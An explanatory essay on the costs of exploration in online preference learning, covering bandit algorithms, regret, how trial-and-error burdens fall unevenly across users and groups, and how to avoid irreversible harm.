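# Who pays for an AI's mistakes while it is still learning a user's preferences

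## What does it cost a user when an AI learns preferences by trial and error?

Online preference learning means inferring what users want from their reactions as they use the system. A feeding robot learns how large a bite someone likes by offering different sizes. An exoskeleton varies how it assists the knee and keeps the version the wearer prefers. A shopping agent buys the wrong coffee, hears a complaint and buys a different one next time. The alternative is to collect all the preference information beforehand, from past records or a questionnaire, and then leave the system fixed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons why that falls short: a new user has no records, a fixed system repeats its mistakes, and people's tastes change.

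An AI that learns by trial and error serves a user before it knows their preferences, so it guesses wrong, interrupts with questions, or withholds help it could have given. The user often, but not always, bears the consequences, and what the system learns may benefit somebody else.

Researchers say a learning system explores when it takes an action with an uncertain result in order to learn from it, and exploits when it takes the action that looks best on present evidence. Never exploring can also leave the user worse off, because the system may settle on a poor choice. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Suppose the 70% action happens to come first and succeeds twice. A "greedy" algorithm, which only exploits, will then keep choosing that action if it started with an estimate of 50% for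 every action, because the untried actions still stand at 50%.

### Bandits, regret and three selection rules

The standard mathematical model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) starts with a version in which an algorithm has a set of actions and T rounds. Each round, it picks one action and observes only that action's reward, which is between 0 and 1.

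A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which a system sees a situation, picks one action and learns only that action's result. In *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits*, Bouneffouf and Rish (2019) give the example of a clinical trial, where the situation is the patient's medical record, the actions are the treatments, and the reward is the outcome. For a feeding robot, the situation might be the food on the plate and the time of day. The system has to learn which action to take in each situation, since an action that suits one may be terrible in another.

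Regret is the total shortfall between what the system achieved and what the best choices would have achieved. Write μ(a) for the average reward of action a, μ* for the average reward of the best action, and aₜ for the action taken in round t. Then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

When context matters, regret is measured against the best action for each situation instead of a single best action. It includes rounds in which the algorithm experiments and rounds in which it exploits a wrong estimate. The cost of exploration is only the part of regret, discomfort or harm that comes from actions tried in order to learn.

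The formula sums regret over all rounds, regardless of who was present in each, so the total is the same whether one person sits through fifty bad rounds or fifty people sit through one each.

Three rules for deciding what to try recur throughout this field, and an example from Russo and colleagues shows how they differ. In the example, an algorithm has tried action 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, action 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and action 3 only five times with 2 successes. A greedy algorithm would take action 1 and probably never return to action 3, even though action 3 might be the best.

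Epsilon-greedy usually takes the action that looks best so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one uniformly at random. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025) describes rules of this kind as widespread in production recommender systems, where in each period the platform shows a randomly drawn item to a random fraction of users. This wastes some of the exploration. Action 2 gets as many exploratory rounds as action 3, although a thousand trials have almost ruled it out, and users who get action 2 in those rounds receive a worse result from which the system learns almost nothing.

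The upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus to each action's average and picks the action with the highest sum. In Slivkins's version the bonus is √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that action, so the bonus shrinks with each try. With T at 10,000, the sums are about 0.74 for action 1, 0.54 for action 2 and 2.32 for action 3, so the algorithm tries action 3 next.

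Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each action's success rate, draws one rate at random from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. Here it would take action 1 about 82% of the time, action 3 about 18% and action 2 practically never. Those figures are also the probabilities, given the data, that each action is the best.

The choice of rule matters more over long runs. Slivkins proves that an algorithm with a fixed block of trials at the start can hold its regret over T rounds to roughly T^(2/3), while rules that adapt to the results can hold it to roughly √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 10,000 versus 1,000 over a million rounds. A recommender system reaches a million rounds quickly, but the wearer of an exoskeleton doesn't, so the first few dozen rounds may matter most to that person.

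### A worked example with two settings

Suppose a device has two settings. Setting A is comfortable 80% of the time and setting B 60%, but nobody knows this in advance. The device tries each setting ten times and then keeps the one that was comfortable more often, choosing by coin toss if they tie. Slivkins calls this rule explore-first.

Ten uses of B produce four failures on average, two more than ten uses of A would have produced. The trials may also lead the device to keep the worse setting. By the binomial distribution, B scores strictly higher than A with probability 10.51%, and the two tie with probability 11.93%. Half the ties go the wrong way, so the device keeps B 16.48% of the time. That mistake leads to 20 more failures on average over the next 100 uses, so the risk of making it adds 3.30 expected failures.

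With three trials of each setting the trials are cheaper and the conclusion is shakier:

| Trials of each setting | Extra failures during trials | Chance of keeping the worse setting | Average extra failures over next 100 uses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.0 | 16.48% | 3.30 | 5.30 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 30.50% | 6.10 | 6.70 |

The longer trial is better here only because 100 uses remain. If only 20 uses remained after the trials, the totals would be 2.66 for ten trials and 1.82 for three, so the shorter trial would be better. The two totals are equal at about 50 remaining uses. A designer therefore has to predict how long a user will keep using the device to decide how much experimenting that user should put up with.

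The averages also don't match any individual user's loss. By the regret formula, about five users in six lose 2 and end up with the better setting, while the sixth loses 22 and ends up with the worse one. That user probably doesn't realize it, since the device tested both settings and chose the one with the better record. A device that kept comparing would eventually correct most such mistakes, but every user would go through more trials.

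### The kinds of cost

The formula was designed to measure bad outcomes, which range from a dull video to a medical emergency. Bouneffouf and Rish give the example of warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely between people. Doctors start patients on 5 mg a day and adjust the dose over a few weeks. A first dose that is too low can lead to a stroke, and one that is too high can lead to internal bleeding. When regret is calculated, later successes can offset a failure, but they can't make up for a stroke, so irreversible harm needs separate rules.

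Query cost is the time and effort a person spends answering the system's questions. The simplest way to model it is to subtract a fixed amount from the algorithm's reward each time it asks. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for requests to compare two actions, so that the algorithm asks only when the two leading options look nearly equal. The designer picks the amount, though, and a question that takes one person two seconds may take a minute for someone who types with their eyes. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), which studies web agents that choose which preferences to ask about, penalizes every attempted question and caps the total for each user. Another approach makes the question part of the service. In *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026), the agent offers its current best guess beside an alternative, and the user picks one. The agent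 chooses an alternative with a small predicted loss and a large expected gain in information. A poor alternative does little damage because the user can always pick the best guess, but the user has to compare two options every round.

Asking questions can replace some of the mistakes an AI would otherwise learn from. Liang and colleagues tested this with household-robot tasks and 40 simulated users, each a language model playing an invented person. Agents that asked before acting made fewer early mistakes than an agent that learned only from corrections. Then the researchers changed the simulated users' tastes. The agent that could only ask beforehand now rarely asked, because its memory already held an answer. After this second round of learning, it succeeded in 35.7% of test tasks, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory, 68.3% for the agent that learned only from corrections, and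 68.8% for one that did both. So if tastes change, asking first does not remove the need for somebody to suffer a mistake and report it. Real users would probably report mistakes less reliably than simulated ones, which don't get tired of doing so.

Users lose some benefit when a system holds back because it has too little information about their preferences. Many systems start from a conservative default, the low-risk behaviour they fall back on until they have learned more about the user. An exoskeleton might give minimal support for the first week, or a shopping agent might buy nothing. This loss counts as regret like any other, since better help was available, but it is easier to miss than a visible mistake such as the wrong coffee, because people rarely complain about support they never knew the device could give.

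A user may also lose trust and leave early, after putting up with the AI's mistakes but before benefiting from what it learns. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) analyses a recommender that must learn which type of user it is serving, when each poor recommendation may drive that user away. In a broad range of cases, the best policy stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) finds in a related model that the best policy is more conservative when the probability of abandonment is high and more aggressive when it is low.

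Counting the users who leave is a poor way to measure the harm from trial and error. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports a live test in which a contextual bandit arranged the pages of an online shop, exploring for the first few days and then moving traffic to the layouts that performed better. The paper treats a steady bounce rate, roughly the share of visitors who leave without going further, as confirmation that the model did not harm the user experience. This is weak evidence, because the bounce rate doesn't capture visitors who stayed but struggled with a worse page.

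### Learning what a person wants and learning what works

A system can be unsure about the user or about the world. A feeding robot can find out whether a user likes tomato by asking. But the user doesn't know whether a certain fork angle will drop the tomato, so someone has to try it. Warfarin dosing also involves uncertainty about the world, because the patient and doctor agree on the goal and only the right dose is unknown.

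The bandit model combines both kinds of uncertainty into one number, the reward. This simplifies the mathematics but hides a practical difference. Questions can replace trials only when the user already knows the answer. The user's reaction also deserves more weight in judging whether a setting is comfortable, where it is nearly decisive, than in judging whether the setting is helping a muscle recover, where it may be a poor guide. Many devices have to learn both at once from the same reactions.

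What a system learns about the world also tends to carry over to other people better than what it learns about one person's tastes. For example, a fork angle that works for one diner probably works for the next, but the next diner may hate the tomato that the first one liked.

### Who pays and who benefits

When an exoskeleton adapts to a single wearer and shares nothing it learns, the wearer goes through all the trials and, if they keep using it, benefits from the improvement. This changes when one model serves many people. Take 100 owners of the two-setting device, each with 100 uses ahead after any trials. If every owner runs a separate ten-trial test, they have about 530 extra failures in total. If the maker copies the first owner's result to all the others, the expected total drops to about 330, but the first owner does all the testing and there is a one-in-six chance that the whole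 group gets the worse setting. The estimates for copying assume that all 100 find the same setting comfortable.

*Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) notes that a user who explores "typically suffers all the downside", while better recommendations later go to many others. Current AI products follow this pattern. *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that Cursor retrains its coding assistant on billions of tokens (word fragments) from live user interactions and can produce a new version every five hours. The company acknowledges that an update may turn out worse, and a programmer's trouble with one version can help improve the next for everyone.

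Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, measured the effect of seeing exploratory videos separately from the effect of a recommender trained on data from them. For four weeks, they split users of Facebook Watch, a video service, into four groups that got the exploratory videos (about 6% of what appeared), the better-trained recommender, both, or neither. Compared with the group that got neither, people who got only the exploratory videos engaged 0.53% less. People who got only the better-trained recommender engaged 0.28% more, which makes them free riders in the technical sense, because they benefited from other people's exploration without sharing the burden. People who got both showed no significant change in viewing or retention. These effects are small, and engagement is the company's measure, which may not match what viewers value. The people who saw exploratory videos also benefited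 directly, forming 0.55% more lasting connections with video creators even without the better-trained recommender.

Some of the benefit of exploration goes to people whose gains an ordinary experiment doesn't isolate. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) reserved slots for new and little-seen videos on a short-video platform with billions of users. They gave the test and control groups separate catalogues, because in a shared catalogue both groups would benefit from the videos that exploration turned up. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each popularity threshold, from 10,000 positive interactions to 10 million, in the test group's catalogue than in the control group's. This helped creators and, presumably, later viewers.

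*Explore-Exploit* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook framework that lets developers configure which users receive exploratory treatment. Its sample configuration explores with probability 0.1, and only when the request is in English. The sample is only an illustration, but a rule like this can shift the burden of exploration from one group of users to another.

An AI's mistakes while it is learning also affect caregivers and bystanders, who are rarely considered in this literature because the reward the AI learns from usually comes from the user or the platform. For example, a carer has to clean up when a feeding robot misjudges a spoonful, and pedestrians have to step aside when a delivery robot tries a new way of passing them.

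When an AI learns by trial and error, its provider suffers mainly through damage to its reputation. In *The Perils of Exploration under Competition*, Aridor (2019) simulated two firms that learn from their users while competing for them. A firm that explores looks worse for a while and loses users, which leaves it with less data to learn from, and it can fall into what Aridor calls a "death spiral". In these simulations, competition tended to favour the greedy algorithm, which never explores, except when one firm had the market to itself for a time before the other entered. The greedy algorithm spared firms the reputational damage of exploring but served consumers badly, because its worse choices went uncorrected.

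## Which users bear the cost when a system learns from many people?

Pooling what a system learns from many people lowers the total loss from exploration, as the example of the 100 device owners showed, but the algorithm then determines who tries the doubtful option. Standard algorithms minimize only the total loss, which can fall very unevenly across users.

### Two groups and three treatments

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) shows this with a grouped bandit, a bandit problem that measures regret separately for each group of people. Its simplest example has two groups and three actions, which could be medical treatments. Group A can take treatment 1 or 2, and group B can take treatment 1 or 3. Treatment 1 is the worst and treatment 3 is the best. Suppose the algorithm starts with full information about how well treatments 2 and 3 work but none about treatment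 1. Someone then has to take treatment 1 until the algorithm has enough data to rule it out.

In a numerical version, the three treatments have average rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. On average, someone in group A who is given treatment 1 loses 0.5 by missing out on treatment 2, while someone in group B loses 0.7 by missing out on treatment 3. The algorithm learns the same thing from either person, so to minimise total regret it should run all the trials in group A. Group B then benefits from the results without bearing any of the loss.

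In this model, ruling out an action that is worse by a gap of Δ takes about 2/Δ² × log T trials over T rounds. Group A on its own would need about 8 log T trials (roughly 64 over 3,000 rounds), for a regret of 4 log T. Group B on its own would need only about half as many, because treatment 1 is so much worse than treatment 3, and its regret would be 2.86 log T. When the groups pool their data, 8 log T trials are enough for both. If group A runs them all, group B's regret falls to almost nothing, while group A's stays at 4 log T.

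Baek and Farias prove that if one group's best available action is worse than every other group's, any policy that minimises total regret in the long run gives that group no benefit from pooling.

The upper-confidence-bound rule produces this automatically, because in the version that Baek and Farias use, an action's bonus grows slowly as rounds pass and shrinks each time the action is tried. Whenever the sum of treatment 1's estimated reward and bonus rises above 0.5, the next person in group A gets that treatment, and the sum falls again before it can reach 0.7. In simulations of 3,000 rounds, group B's regret stopped rising after about 200 rounds.

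### Dividing the trials by bargaining

Baek and Farias judge fairness by each group's gain from pooling, which is its regret if it learned alone minus its regret in the pooled system. They then apply the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950 for dividing the benefits of an agreement. It picks the division that maximises the product of everyone's gains. The policy with the least total regret leaves at least one group with no gain, so its product is zero, the worst possible score.

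Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. No other outcome may make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Parties in identical positions must get identical results. The outcome must stay the same if one party's gains are measured in different units, or if alternatives that the parties would not have chosen are removed. In effect, the rule shifts trials from group A to group B as long as group A's gain rises by a larger percentage than group B's gain falls.

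The algorithm that does this keeps recalculating each group's share of the trials as its estimates improve. When someone arrives, it checks whether their group has done less than its share of trials for any action that still needs testing. If so, the person gets that action. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses the action it currently estimates is best for them.

Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, use a different standard. They minimise the regret of whichever group has the most. Applying each standard to the two-group example gives these long-run regrets, in multiples of log T:

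| Rule | Group A | Group B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Least total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Smallest regret for the worst-off group | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Under Nash bargaining, group B runs about a quarter of the trials, and total regret rises by 10% in the long run, though it rose by 4.7% in Baek and Farias's 3,000-round simulation. Considering only the worst-off group raises the total more, and can also leave another group worse off than if it had learned alone. Suppose treatment 1 were only 0.1 worse than group A's alternative but 0.9 worse than group B's. Equalising the two groups' regrets would then raise group B's to 18, from the 2.2 it would have had alone. Nash bargaining never leaves a group worse off than learning alone, because it starts from what each group would have lost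 without the others.

Blanchard and Goyal's guarantee has the advantage of covering any finite number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, whereas Baek and Farias's holds only in the limit. It also gives an idea of how much pooling can help. If every group can take every action, the worst-off group's regret shrinks by a factor of about the square root of the number of groups, so with 100 groups it would be about a tenth of what each would face alone. Pooling doesn't help groups that have no actions in common.

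The price of fairness, meaning the share of the saving from pooling that the Nash solution gives up, depends heavily on which groups can take which actions. Baek and Farias calculated it for 500 randomly generated problems in each of several designs. When each group had an even chance of access to each action, the median was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. When one group could take every action and the others only two each, the median was 32.7% with three groups and 52.1% with fifty.

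### The warfarin simulation

Baek and Farias also applied their method to dosing the blood thinner warfarin. They used records of about 5,700 patients and split them into three racial groups, labelled only A, B and C. The regrets were as follows:

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Least total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
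| Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

The policy with the least total regret put 71.1 of the 78.6 units of regret, or 90%, on group C. Compared with learning alone, pooling lowered group C's regret by only 7.6 and group B's by 69.2. The fair policy cut group C's regret to 54.0 and more than tripled its gain from pooling, while total regret rose by only 1%. (The paper's discussion lists group B as gaining the least, but its table shows that group C did.) Under the fair policy, group C still bore 68% of the total regret and group A bore none, because Nash bargaining balances the gains from pooling rather than the losses.

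Baek and Farias fitted a linear model to the records and calculated how much exploration each policy would need in the long run, so the figures are multiples of log T, not patient outcomes. No patient received a dose from either policy. The model's reward depends only on whether a dose falls in the correct one of three ranges, so a wrong dose that causes a stroke counts the same as one that does no harm. The figures are also group totals, which don't show how much any one patient would lose.

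When the same patients were grouped by age instead, the fair policy shifted little of the regret. Patients under 70 bore 151.6 of 174.8 units under the policy with the least total regret and 149.3 of 178.7 under the fair one. Baek and Farias point out that age was one of the model's inputs, so younger and older patients always had different inputs and the algorithm had fewer chances to apply what it learned from one group to the other. The simulation is good evidence that an ordinary objective can put most of the exploration on one group and that redistributing it can add little to total regret, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a clinic.

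### Free riders and early arrivals

The algorithm makes Group B in the first example a free rider, but people can also free-ride by choice. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) models several diners choosing among the same restaurants. A self-reliant diner learns only from their own meals, and their regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of meals, even if they use a good strategy. A free rider who watches the self-reliant diner can keep regret below a constant forever. If everyone has the same tastes, the free rider can do this by counting the other diner's visits, without seeing their ratings, because a competent learner ends up going mostly to the best restaurant.

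Free riding does not directly harm diners who rely on their own experience, but if everyone waits for somebody else to try the new restaurant, nobody finds out whether it's any good.

Free riding is harder when tastes differ. Jung and colleagues describe each diner by the weight they give to features such as decor, noise and vegetarian options. The free rider has to know the other diners' tastes as well as their ratings, and the paper's guarantee requires the free rider's tastes to be a blend of the others' with fairly small coefficients. Other people's ratings carry no information about a feature that only one diner cares about. People with unusual preferences may therefore have to do their own exploring even in a system with millions of users.

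The order in which people arrive can also affect who is harmed by the system's mistakes. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies users who have identical preferences and come back repeatedly, as drivers do with a navigation app. Conditions change from day to day but stay the same within a day, so what the app learns from the first driver's trip is useful for the second.

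Suppose a navigation app has two drivers and two routes, and each route's quality on a given day is a random number between 0 and 1. The app sends the first driver down route 1. If the quality turns out to be at least 0.5, it sends the second driver the same way. Otherwise, it sends the second driver down route 2. The average route quality is 0.5 for the first driver and 0.625 for the second. If the same person always leaves first, the total gap grows by an average of 0.125 a day, reaching about 31 after 250 working days. A shift worker who always leaves at five in the morning would get worse routes on average than later drivers, who benefit from what the app learns on the shift worker's trips.

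If the order is random each day, Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the largest gap between any two users grows only with about the square root of the number of days. If the app can nudge people to change places, the gap stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of days. They also design an algorithm that caps the gap directly, though only for uniformly random rewards, as in this example. With a cap of 1, it achieves almost half the extra benefit that a system can get by allowing gaps.

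New users of an established service may be worse off than regular ones. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) looked for the point at which adding unfamiliar recommendations stops helping a user, and reports that people with short histories reach it sooner. If so, a service that shows everyone the same share of unfamiliar items burdens its newcomers more. The evidence is weak, though. The study used old records from a film-rating site and a music service, so the users never saw the recommendations. One of its two measures of benefit was whether the item a person chose next appeared in the model's list. It also relied on differences between standard models instead of deliberately varying the amount of exploration.

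Studies of how to help new users often don't address how bad suggestions are distributed among users. Karzand and Bresler (2025), in *Optimal Sequential Recommendations*, prove that a recommender can reduce the number of disliked suggestions by grouping similar users and similar items at the same time. They also find that the best algorithm should deliberately leave some kinds of item unexplored. They measure regret as the expected number of disliked items per user, averaged over all users, so it doesn't show which users get the bad suggestions.

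### When a majority makes a minority worse off

So far, when the system minimizes total regret, the people who do most of the exploring have been no worse off than if it had learned from each of them alone. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) show in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that one group's presence can also worsen another group's results. They call this a negative group externality.

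Their example involves two bridges of nearly equal quality. Most drivers can use only bridge 1 because of where they live. In the minority, some drivers can use only bridge 2, and others, who live in between, can use either. The app therefore has a choice only for the drivers in between, and it chooses using a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule. Because the bridges are so similar, the rule's bonus for uncertainty matters more than the measured difference, so the app keeps picking whichever bridge it has less data on.

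If the app serves only the minority, it has more data on bridge 2, so it sends the drivers in between over bridge 1. Once the majority joins, the app has far more data on bridge 1 and sends those drivers over bridge 2. If bridge 2 is slightly worse, they get the worse route because of data from people who had no choice of bridge. Over T users, the minority's regret is on the order of √T with the majority present and constant without it. If bridge 1 is worse, the majority's presence helps the minority.

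Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always give the minority the better of the two results. An algorithm that does well when bridge 2 is worse must sometimes do badly when bridge 1 is worse, because it can't tell the two situations apart in the time available. The problem comes entirely from having to learn which bridge is better. The groups' interests don't conflict, since sending the drivers in between over the better bridge would harm nobody.

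Baek and Farias reply that the harm disappears in the long run. Raghavan and colleagues first fix the number of rounds, T, and then choose two bridges too similar to distinguish in that time. If the bridges stay the same and the rounds continue indefinitely, the algorithm eventually tells them apart. Baek and Farias divide regret by log T and let T go to infinity, and by that measure the majority can only help.

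The mathematics is right, but it doesn't help the people who use the system early on. Any fixed loss, however large, shrinks to zero when divided by something that grows without limit, so even a disastrous first year would not affect this measure. In the bridge example, ignoring constants, the minority loses roughly 100 units while the app serves its first 10,000 users. Drivers who have moved away by then don't get back what they lost. But each bad trip in the example is only slightly worse than the alternative, because the bridges are nearly identical. The example shows that the harm can occur, not that it is common or severe.

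The warfarin figures also describe only the long run, so the same objection applies to them. The objection is weaker against the imbalance in Baek and Farias's two-group simulation, which appeared within a few hundred rounds.

### When nobody needs to explore on purpose

A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best, would remove much of the unfairness and answer some of the ethical concerns about autonomous experimentation that Bird and colleagues raised in 2016. It can settle on a poor choice, but when its users are varied enough, it can learn a lot without deliberately experimenting on them.

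*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) gives a condition under which a system can learn about every option while giving each person the one that currently looks best. Suppose a clinic has two treatments and its patients differ in many ways. Each treatment will look best for some patients, so the clinic collects data on both by giving each patient the one that looks best. The condition is called covariate diversity. If X is the list of a patient's characteristics, then for every vector u the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] must be at least some fixed λ₀ > 0. This means that whatever the algorithm's current estimates are, the patients who get each treatment must still differ from one another in every characteristic that the model uses.

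With two actions and this condition, the greedy algorithm's regret grows as slowly as that of the best algorithms that explore. With more actions, or without the condition, it may still succeed but has some chance of never finding the right policy. Since nobody knows in advance which case applies, Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First. It starts greedy, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and begins to explore only if they aren't.

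Raghavan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a model in which one set of weights describes all users and small random variations affect every feature of every option. Under these conditions, a greedy algorithm almost matches the best possible regret, and the harm that a majority can do to a minority nearly vanishes. This strong result depends heavily on the single set of weights, which makes data from any user informative about all the others.

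The greedy algorithm also has some practical support. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which it beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400. That comparison measured total regret, so it can't show how the algorithm treated small groups within each dataset.

A greedy algorithm is most likely to go wrong with small groups. The device described earlier has two settings, which are comfortable 80% and 60% of the time. If the algorithm starts by trying each setting once, there is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the better one fails and the worse one succeeds. The better setting's average then stays at zero, and the algorithm never tries it again.

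*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for this kind of trap when the number of possible reward patterns is finite. The condition is the existence of what the paper calls a decoy, a false reward pattern in which an inferior action is the best one and has exactly the results it has in reality. An algorithm whose estimates match a decoy keeps taking the inferior action, and the results never contradict those estimates. A greedy algorithm that starts by trying each action once has some chance, possibly tiny, of getting stuck forever if a decoy exists, and succeeds if none does.

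Varied users rule out decoys in the standard linear model, but only if they vary in the right way. One proof by Slivkins and colleagues uses a feature that only one action has. If the algorithm wrongly rates that feature as bad, it never takes the action, and results from the other actions can't correct the error.

A rare trait could have the same effect. Suppose a few exoskeleton wearers have a stiff ankle and do best with setting B, but the first of them had a bad day with it. A greedy system would give setting A to every later wearer with a stiff ankle. If A works tolerably well, the records look fine, and the thousands of wearers with ordinary ankles provide no evidence about how B suits a stiff one. Under Bastani and colleagues' condition, the guarantee is fragile here, because λ₀ can't be more than 0.01 if one person in a hundred has a yes-or-no trait. If the model doesn't record the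 trait, the system can't learn to treat these people differently however long it runs.

A greedy system can spare its users deliberate experiments and still leave a few of them with worse results indefinitely. It's probably a reasonable choice when users vary a lot and the model captures how they differ. People with rare needs may themselves benefit from some deliberate exploration.

### Persuading or paying people to explore

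Everything above assumes the system picks the action. On many platforms it can only recommend, and users may prefer the familiar option. Relying on users who volunteer to try something new biases the data, because they aren't typical. In Microsoft's *Incentivizing information explorers (when they’d really rather exploit)*, Slivkins gives the example of a new Steven Seagal film, whose ratings come mainly from a small group of fans.

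Kremer, Mansour and Perry's *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014) started a line of work in which the system persuades users by controlling what they know. To see why users need persuading, suppose restaurant A is worth either 0.2 or 0.8 to every diner and restaurant B is worth either 0 or 0.9, with equal probability in each case. A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.45, so the first diner picks A and reports the result. If A turned out to be worth 0.2, the second diner will gladly try B. If A was worth 0.8, the second diner loses 0.35 on average by trying B, even though later diners would benefit from knowing about it.

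The system can still get the second diner to try B by withholding the first diner's report and saying only "try B". It says this whenever A was bad, and also in a fraction p of the cases where A was good. Following the advice gains the second diner 0.25 on average if A was bad and loses 0.35 if A was good. The advice is worth following as long as 0.25 is at least 0.35p, so p can be as high as 71%.

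On average, then, the second diner loses nothing by following the advice. But a diner who gets B when A was good loses 0.35 on average, and would have refused if the system had shared what it knew. Exploration still causes losses when the system persuades people to take part, but the people who lose get the same advice as those who benefit, so nobody can tell which group they are in.

Immorlica and colleagues extend this approach to users with different preferences, and find that the system can never persuade some types of user to try some actions. Keeping users' types private can make this worse. In one example with two types of user, a system that knows the first user's type can learn from that user's result which action suits which type, and later users can then average 3 points each. If types stay private, the system learns nothing from the result, everyone keeps taking the action that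 looked best at the start, and the average stays at 2.5. A greater variety of users helps exploration when the system knows their types, but can hinder it otherwise.

These are mathematical results about idealised users who know the system's policy, calculate probabilities correctly and trust the system to do what it announced. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) tries to relax part of this by dropping the assumption of a known prior, the shared starting belief about how good each action is. It also covers rewards that drift slowly over time. The theory can't settle whether real users would keep following recommendations that are sometimes experiments.

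*Incentivizing Exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) proposes an alternative, which is to pay users to try uncertain options. In the restaurant example, the system could tell the second diner that A is good and offer 0.35 to try B. There is an even chance that B is better by 0.1, so each later diner gains 0.05 on average, and the expected gains of seven later diners equal the payment. The second diner then knows about the experiment, and the platform bears its expected cost.

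*Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) notes that persuasion only works once the system has some data to keep secret, and that collecting those first data can be extremely slow. Payments can avoid this delay in some applications, but regulation and ethics may rule them out in others.

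## Can a system learn without risking harm that cannot be undone?

Paying someone to try an uncertain option is reasonable when the worst outcome is a bad meal, but payment doesn't make the trial acceptable when the worst outcome is choking. Most bandit algorithms don't distinguish between these outcomes because they give both a reward of zero.

### Why standard algorithms can try everything

The upper-confidence-bound rule is an example of "optimism under uncertainty", which means treating an option as good until the data show otherwise. This is sensible when every reward lies between 0 and 1, because a single bad trial then loses at most 1 unit of reward, which has a negligible effect on the average over a million rounds.

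Suppose instead that one bad trial can lose a million units. A system that gains one unit in each good round would need a million good rounds to make up for that loss, and it would get no more rounds if the trial killed the user. Optimism is dangerous here because it leads the system to prefer the options it knows least about.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes a system can recover from any error. In bandit problems, the limit on rewards makes every error recoverable. In problems where actions change the situation, researchers usually assume that the system periodically returns to its starting point, or that it can get from any situation to any other. Others avoid the issue by defining regret relative to the best that any policy could do from the system's current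 situation. By that measure, a robot that has broken its user's wrist has no further regret if it then does as well as any robot could for someone with a broken wrist.

Whether an error is reversible can also depend on who is nearby. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. The arm can't get it back, but a person can pick it up, which takes a few seconds of their time. Some harms, such as a severe burn, can't be undone no matter who is nearby.

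### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose a system must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and neither can be undone. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The system can only guess, so it ends up in Hell half the time. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round and Hell gives 0, the expected loss over T rounds is about T/2, and the average loss per round does not fall as T grows. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes a harsher version in which one action has an unboundedly good reward and the other an unboundedly bad one, so the loss from a wrong guess has no limit.

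The system can tell the two actions apart only by taking the one that does the damage, so a cleverer algorithm wouldn't help. The designer has to supply something extra, such as a fallback that is always safe or a person to ask.

### Acting only in familiar situations

Liaw and Plaut study a system that has a safe fallback but cannot ask anyone for help. In each round, the system sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either commits, by following a policy it learned earlier, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The system learns nothing by abstaining, because it sees the result of committing only when it commits.

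The point x = 0 represents the conditions in which the policy learned its task, where committing earns a positive reward. The distance from that point, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Committing in similar situations must earn similar rewards. Formally, the reward r for committing is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that |r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖, where L limits how fast the reward can change.

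Suppose the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance. At distance 0.5 the system gains 0.5, at distance 1 it breaks even, and at distance 100 it loses 99. If it knew this formula, it would commit up to distance 1 and abstain beyond it. But it doesn't, and it can't tell whether the policy still works at distance 100 without trying it there.

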